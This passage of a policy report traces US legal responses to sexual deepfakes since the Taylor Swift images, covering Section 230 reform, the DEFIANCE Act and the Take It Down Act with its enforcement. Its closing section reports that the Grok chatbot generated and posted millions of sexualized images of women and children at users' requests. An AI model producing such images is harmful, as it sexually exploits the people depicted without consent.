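Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had run a technology company for 30 years, raised the most direct objection at the hearing. He favored some reform but argued that few early websites would have hosted users' posts if anyone defamed in a post could sue the site. He also pointed out that lawsuits cost money even when a company has behaved responsibly. The following month, ITIF's *Debunking Two Big Myths From the Recent Hearing on Sunsetting Section 230* (2024) argued that the law remained an important protection for services of all sizes.

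In her written testimony, Franks had answered that newspapers and television companies can be sued and have not collapsed. The comparison with newspapers is fairly weak, because X cannot read every post before it appears, the way an editor can read a newspaper before it is printed. Franks acknowledged the difference at the hearing and suggested booksellers as a closer match. A rule based on what a platform knows would deal with part of Obernolte's objection, since a small site would not have to check every post in advance. The site might still delete lawful posts after a complaint to avoid paying a lawyer. The Swift images are an easy case in this respect, because X's rules already banned them and the public would have lost very little from their deletion.

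Others wanted to go much further than Franks. Allison Stanger, a political scientist who testified beside her, called for repealing (c)(1). In his *Opening Statement of Ranking Member Frank Pallone, Jr* (2024) at a hearing on May 22, Pallone discussed a draft bill to end Section 230 altogether after 2025, which he and the committee's Republican chair had circulated.

### Whether existing law was enough

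Obernolte also suggested that victims and prosecutors already had other ways to pursue a platform that took part in a crime. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a similar argument against new deepfake legislation in *Protecting Taylor Swift from Deepfake Nudes Doesn't Require a New Civil Right*, published on February 12, 2024. It argued that state laws already protected people against the misuse of their likeness and against false and harmful portrayals.

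The foundation was mainly criticizing a different bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, which would have given everyone a property right in their voice and likeness that they could sell or leave to their heirs. The foundation objected that a company distributing a tool for making deepfakes could owe up to $50,000 per violation, while a person who used the tool maliciously would owe up to $5,000. Neither bill that Franks analyzed created such a right, so most of this criticism does not apply to them. The claim about existing law does apply, but it is weak because the foundation itself described the right of publicity as a protection against commercial use, and someone who posts a deepfake for attention is not usually selling anything.

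Carl Szabo, general counsel of NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, made a broader version of the argument at the March hearing. In his *Testimony of Carl Szabo* (2024), he argued that laws on harassment, defamation, fraud, identity theft and copyright already covered the vast majority of malicious deepfakes. His main example was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. A voice authentication company traced the audio to software from ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible, and the authorities began investigating under existing law.

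The example works because deceiving voters in that way was already illegal. There was no equivalent federal crime for a sexual deepfake of an adult, so tracing the maker of the Swift images would not by itself have given federal prosecutors a charge to bring. Szabo accepted that nonconsensual deepfake pornography might need new legislation and supported a bill against sharing it with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate. The bill would have exempted material clearly labeled as synthetic.

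Franks opposed both features. The man who reposted a Swift image for followers would not have broken Szabo's preferred law, because he did not intend to harass her. Someone who did intend to harass her could have avoided liability by clearly labeling the image as made with AI.

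## The DEFIANCE Act and the Take It Down Act, 2024 to 2026

Franks had asked Congress to create a federal crime and a right to sue in the same law, but Congress split them between two bills. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, made it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery and required platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, had passed the Senate twice but had not received a House vote as of early December 2026.

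### The DEFIANCE Act's two passages through the Senate

On June 12, 2024, Durbin asked the Senate to pass DEFIANCE by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. She supported the bill's aim, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024), but feared that platforms would face lawsuits over deepfakes they didn't know they were hosting. She preferred a bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, which became the Take It Down Act.

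Durbin replied that DEFIANCE created no liability for technology platforms and covered only people who knew that the victim had not consented, or recklessly disregarded whether she had. This largely answers Lummis's objection, because a company that does not know an image exists can hardly be reckless about it. The bill she preferred later burdened platforms far more than DEFIANCE would have.

The Senate passed DEFIANCE unanimously that July. The House never voted on it, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Its sponsors announced a new version on May 21, 2025, two days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act. A victim could recover $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks legislators' positions on the bill. She could instead claim her actual losses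 and the defendant's profits.

The new version also covers anyone who knowingly makes a sexual deepfake without consent, so a victim could sue a student who made one of her and kept it on his laptop. Courts could let her use a pseudonym, which partly addresses the concern that a lawsuit draws attention to the images, though a pseudonym would do little for someone as recognizable as Swift.

The Senate passed this version on January 13, 2026, during a scandal over sexualized images made by Grok, the AI chatbot on X. The House has received the bill but has neither sent it to a committee nor voted on it. In July, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the bill's lead House Democrat, a victory before a possible presidential run in 2028. Ocasio-Cortez also blamed the delay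 on her name being on the bill, according to *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (DeFrank, 2026). She has an obvious interest in that explanation, and the Raw Story account is second-hand.

Few people oppose the bill openly. Semblen listed no member of Congress as an opponent, although it had found clear statements of support from only eight. OpenAI became the first AI company to endorse the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to press for a vote, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported. The House had still not voted on December 2. If it doesn't vote before this Congress ends, the sponsors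 will have to start again, Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warned.

### What the Take It Down Act made a crime

The Take It Down Act moved faster than the DEFIANCE Act. Senator Cory Booker held it up in mid-2024 over its vague language and broad criminal penalties, then negotiated modest changes, according to Techdirt's *A Takedown Of The Take It Down Act*. The Senate passed it unanimously on February 13, 2025, and the House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2.

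The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is authentic or fabricated. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publication was intended to cause, or did cause, psychological, financial or reputational harm. The crime does not cover matters of public concern or anything the person had voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. Williams (2025) reported in *A "Victory for Survivors" or "Bittersweet News"* that the maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

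Franks got much of what she had asked for, but only half of it is law.

| What Franks asked for in 2024 | Take It Down Act (law) | DEFIANCE Act (passed by the Senate only) |
|---|---|---|
| A federal crime | Yes | No |
| A right for victims to sue | No | Yes |
| No need to prove intent to harm | Yes, if publication caused harm | Yes |
| Coverage of authentic images | Yes | Would expand the existing right to sue over them |

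Under the Take It Down Act, a man who posted a deepfake of Swift today to gain followers could be convicted even if he had no wish to hurt her. Prosecutors would need evidence that the post harmed her, which New York's criminal statute does not require. They could not use the Act to charge anyone for posts made in January 2024, because the Constitution bars retroactive criminal laws.

New posts of the same Swift images might also fall outside the Act. It covers a fabricated image only if a reasonable person could not distinguish it from an authentic one, and some observers thought the Swift images were obviously fake. Franks had similarly limited her recommended minimum to realistic images, but this limit is in some tension with her argument that a deepfake can humiliate someone even when nobody believes it.

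### How much the Swift images mattered

DEFIANCE began partly as a response to the Swift images, which its sponsors cited when they introduced it. Durbin did not name Swift in his June 2024 speech, but spoke about Ocasio-Cortez, a target of sexual deepfakes, and at least 22 students at an Illinois high school. In the Senate in January 2026, he pointed to Grok, according to Axios' *Sen. Dick Durbin moves to fast-track AI deepfakes bill*. The Swift episode therefore helps explain why the bill appeared when it did, but not why the Senate passed it a second time.

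Techdirt traced the Take It Down Act to what happened to two high school students in October 2023, three months before the Swift images spread. Cruz's website presented the bill as protection for teenagers, according to *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* (Williams, 2025). After the House vote, Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos* quoted remarks by Cruz and Klobuchar that refer to victims in general and don't mention Swift. The sponsors may have named her elsewhere, but teenage victims were central to their case. Melania Trump then took up the cause and hosted an event with victims and lawmakers in March 2025.

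Franks distrusted this momentum. In the podcast *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies*, published on May 6, 2025, DiResta, Franks and colleagues discussed why the bill had succeeded. Franks said narrower bills had failed almost every year since 2016. Civil liberties groups had objected to some of them, and Republicans had seen deepfake bills as an attempt to police misinformation. She found it "very suspicious" that people who had called the earlier bills too broad now supported a much broader one. She did not accuse the sponsors generally of bad faith, but she thought some people saw the law as a political weapon.

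Franks didn't mention Swift in that discussion. She appears to have made no public remark about whether the episode helped either bill.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, gave the other guests a more ordinary explanation, that AI had made the abuse so common that the public was hearing about it from schools, and that years of advocacy had prepared Congress to act. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology suggested that technology companies supported the bill because it would be cheaper to carry out than rival proposals. Franks replied that victims had been telling compelling stories for a decade. She was right, but image generators had become far easier to use in the meantime. That change is a good reason for Congress to have acted on deepfakes in 2024 and 2025, though it does not explain why legislators preferred a broader bill that also covered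 authentic images.

### Why Franks opposed the removal rule

Franks supported the criminal part of the Take It Down Act and opposed its notice and removal rule. In a LinkedIn post that Williams quotes, she called the bill's passage "bittersweet." She was pleased that the bill used much of the language she had drafted, but called the removal rule a "poison pill" that would probably hurt victims more than help them. CCRI took the same position in a statement after the House vote.

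The rule requires a platform to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted or someone acting for her. The platform must also try to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule.

Franks told DiResta that the rule was both too broad and too narrow. The criminal part defines the offense carefully and makes exceptions, including one for matters of public concern. The removal part has no such exceptions, so a platform might have to take down an image that nobody could be prosecuted for posting. She thought a court could strike down the rule as overbroad and vague, and hoped that technology companies would ask for an injunction.

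The removal rule may be too narrow because it takes its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law on the right to sue, which Congress wrote for authentic images. Franks concluded that platforms might have no duty to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service agreed that it was unclear whether the 2022 law covered altered images. But the criminal part of the Take It Down Act treats a digital forgery as a type of intimate image, and a court could rely on that to apply the removal rule to deepfakes. That seems more likely, because Congress advertised the Act as a remedy for deepfakes.

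Franks also worried that moderators would have so many false complaints to read that they would be slow to reach the real ones. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that lets copyright owners demand removals, someone who knowingly misrepresents a claim can be held liable. The Take It Down Act has no equivalent penalty. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, explained that the act also protects platforms that remove lawful images by mistake, which gives them a reason to delete first. Even with the copyright law's penalties, Gizmodo reported more than 30,000 false notices between June 2019 and January 2020.

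Her fourth objection was selective enforcement. CCRI said the FTC's chair had promised to punish platforms on ideological grounds, according to *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*. Trump had told Congress he would use the bill, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online." Franks doubted X had much to fear while its owner, Elon Musk, was close to Trump. She also thought attacks on large technology companies distracted from the smaller sites that are among the worst distributors. The Act also lets the FTC pursue nonprofits, though she could not think of a nonprofit among the worst offenders.

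Franks's one serious complaint about the criminal part was that it exempts a person who publishes an image of himself. She argued that this wording could protect a man who shares a sexual image showing both himself and a woman who has not consented, and said she had repeatedly raised the problem with the sponsors. Prosecutors could answer that the man also published an image of the woman, but the exemption still gives him an argument that Congress could easily have removed.

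### The case for removing images quickly

Supporters of the Act replied that victims could not wait for a better bill. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher, told Williams that she had thought back to the morning she found deepfakes of herself, and that young women targeted this way had no recourse. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation welcomed a route to quick removal in its statement *TAKE IT DOWN Act Signed Into Law* (2025).

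Conner added that many victims don't want to go to court and only want the image gone. This is a weakness in Franks's preferred alternative, which was to reform Section 230 so that companies would have a reason to act because victims could sue them. That reform would do little to help a victim get an image removed within a day unless the platform already feared a lawsuit.

Congress could still have addressed false requests. Representative Frank Pallone proposed an amendment to reduce them, but the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted it down. Conner cautioned that making people swear to a request under penalty of perjury could discourage genuine victims as well as liars. Penalizing only knowingly false requests would reduce that risk but not remove it.

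The rule would have made little difference to the most viral Swift post. X took it down after about 17 hours, well within the 48-hour limit, but it had already drawn tens of millions of views. Reports from fans would not have started the 48-hour period unless Swift had authorized them. The duty to look for copies would have been more useful to her, because other accounts kept reposting the images.

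### Enforcement up to December 2026

In September 2026, James Strahler became the first person sentenced under the Act, receiving 15 years in prison, according to Cole (2026) in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. His crimes involved authentic and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum for one offense is three years, so other charges or multiple counts must account for most of the sentence. The case provides little evidence about Franks's main concern in 2024, because Strahler's threats plainly showed that he meant to hurt his victims, and a law requiring intent to harm could have reached him.

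Other cases may test the Act more directly. In July, Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relayed a report that federal prosecutors had found it useful but that some of the cases raised serious questions. In June, the Justice Department seized websites that had published sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Seizing a site removes a distributor of the images even when their creators remain anonymous, and anonymity was one of the main obstacles in Swift's case.

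The FTC has done less, and does not appear to have brought a case against any platform under the Take It Down Act. Platforms had to comply with the removal rule from May 19, 2026, and the next day Newsroom America reported that the agency had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to report a platform that had ignored a removal request for 48 hours.

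The lack of cases so far is consistent with Franks's June 2025 prediction that the FTC would never use its powers against the worst companies. But the rule has been in force for less than seven months, and investigations often take longer. The agency could be showing political favoritism, or it could be slow or understaffed, which Franks had also worried about.

### Voluntary commitments and Grok

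In September 2024, between the two Senate votes on DEFIANCE, the White House announced voluntary commitments by technology companies to reduce image-based sexual abuse. Little of Franks's reaction is on record. George Washington Law School said, in its own words rather than hers, that her NBC News interview was about the delay in holding companies responsible for preventing abuse of their products before it happens. That description fits her testimony that companies take few precautions when the law gives them no reason to.

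In June 2025, X users were asking the chatbot Grok to edit women's selfies into sexualized pictures without nudity, and Grok posted the results publicly. Franks told Spitfire News, for *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, that there was a plausible argument for prosecution under the Take It Down Act, but that it would be "complicated" because Grok is an AI system, not a person. She called the chances of any legal theory succeeding "pretty slim still" and did not want to give victims false hope.

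The abuse grew sharply after Grok gained a photo-editing feature on December 29, 2025. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI*. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy*. The US government did much less, although the criminal part of the Take It Down Act had been law for seven months. The Act's removal rule was not yet in force.

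Franks told Field (2026), in *Grok is undressing children*, that US law on the images Grok made was "pretty murky". Many showed women in underwear or swimwear, and she was unsure how many showed actual nudity or sexual situations. She wanted to see whether prosecutors would argue that a company commits the new crime when its chatbot creates such images. They would have to charge the company and prove that it knowingly published them. John Langford, a lawyer who teaches at Yale, told Field that questions about knowledge would make a case against Grok or its developer, xAI, very difficult. Evidence that managers knew what Grok was posting and left the feature running would help, though a jury might still want proof that they knew about particular images.

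By May 2026 Franks had become more critical of Congress. In The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, dated May 11 in GW Law's *Undressed by Algorithm* (2026), she again described her efforts to correct the exemption for people who appear in an image. A year earlier she had assumed that the sponsors were trying to protect people who share pictures of themselves. Now she said their failure to fix the wording "makes me think it wasn't a mistake." She offered no other evidence that it was deliberate, and legislators often leave errors in a law because reopening it is difficult.

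She was more confident about Section 230. As she had told Congress in 2024, the law does not protect a company from liability for content it helps to create. She told The Politic that Grok "easily" met that test even though a user writes the prompt, so Section 230 should not protect its operator. This would distinguish Grok from the Swift case, in which X hosted images that users had made elsewhere. A woman suing over a Grok image would still need a claim against the company, which the Take It Down Act does not give her.
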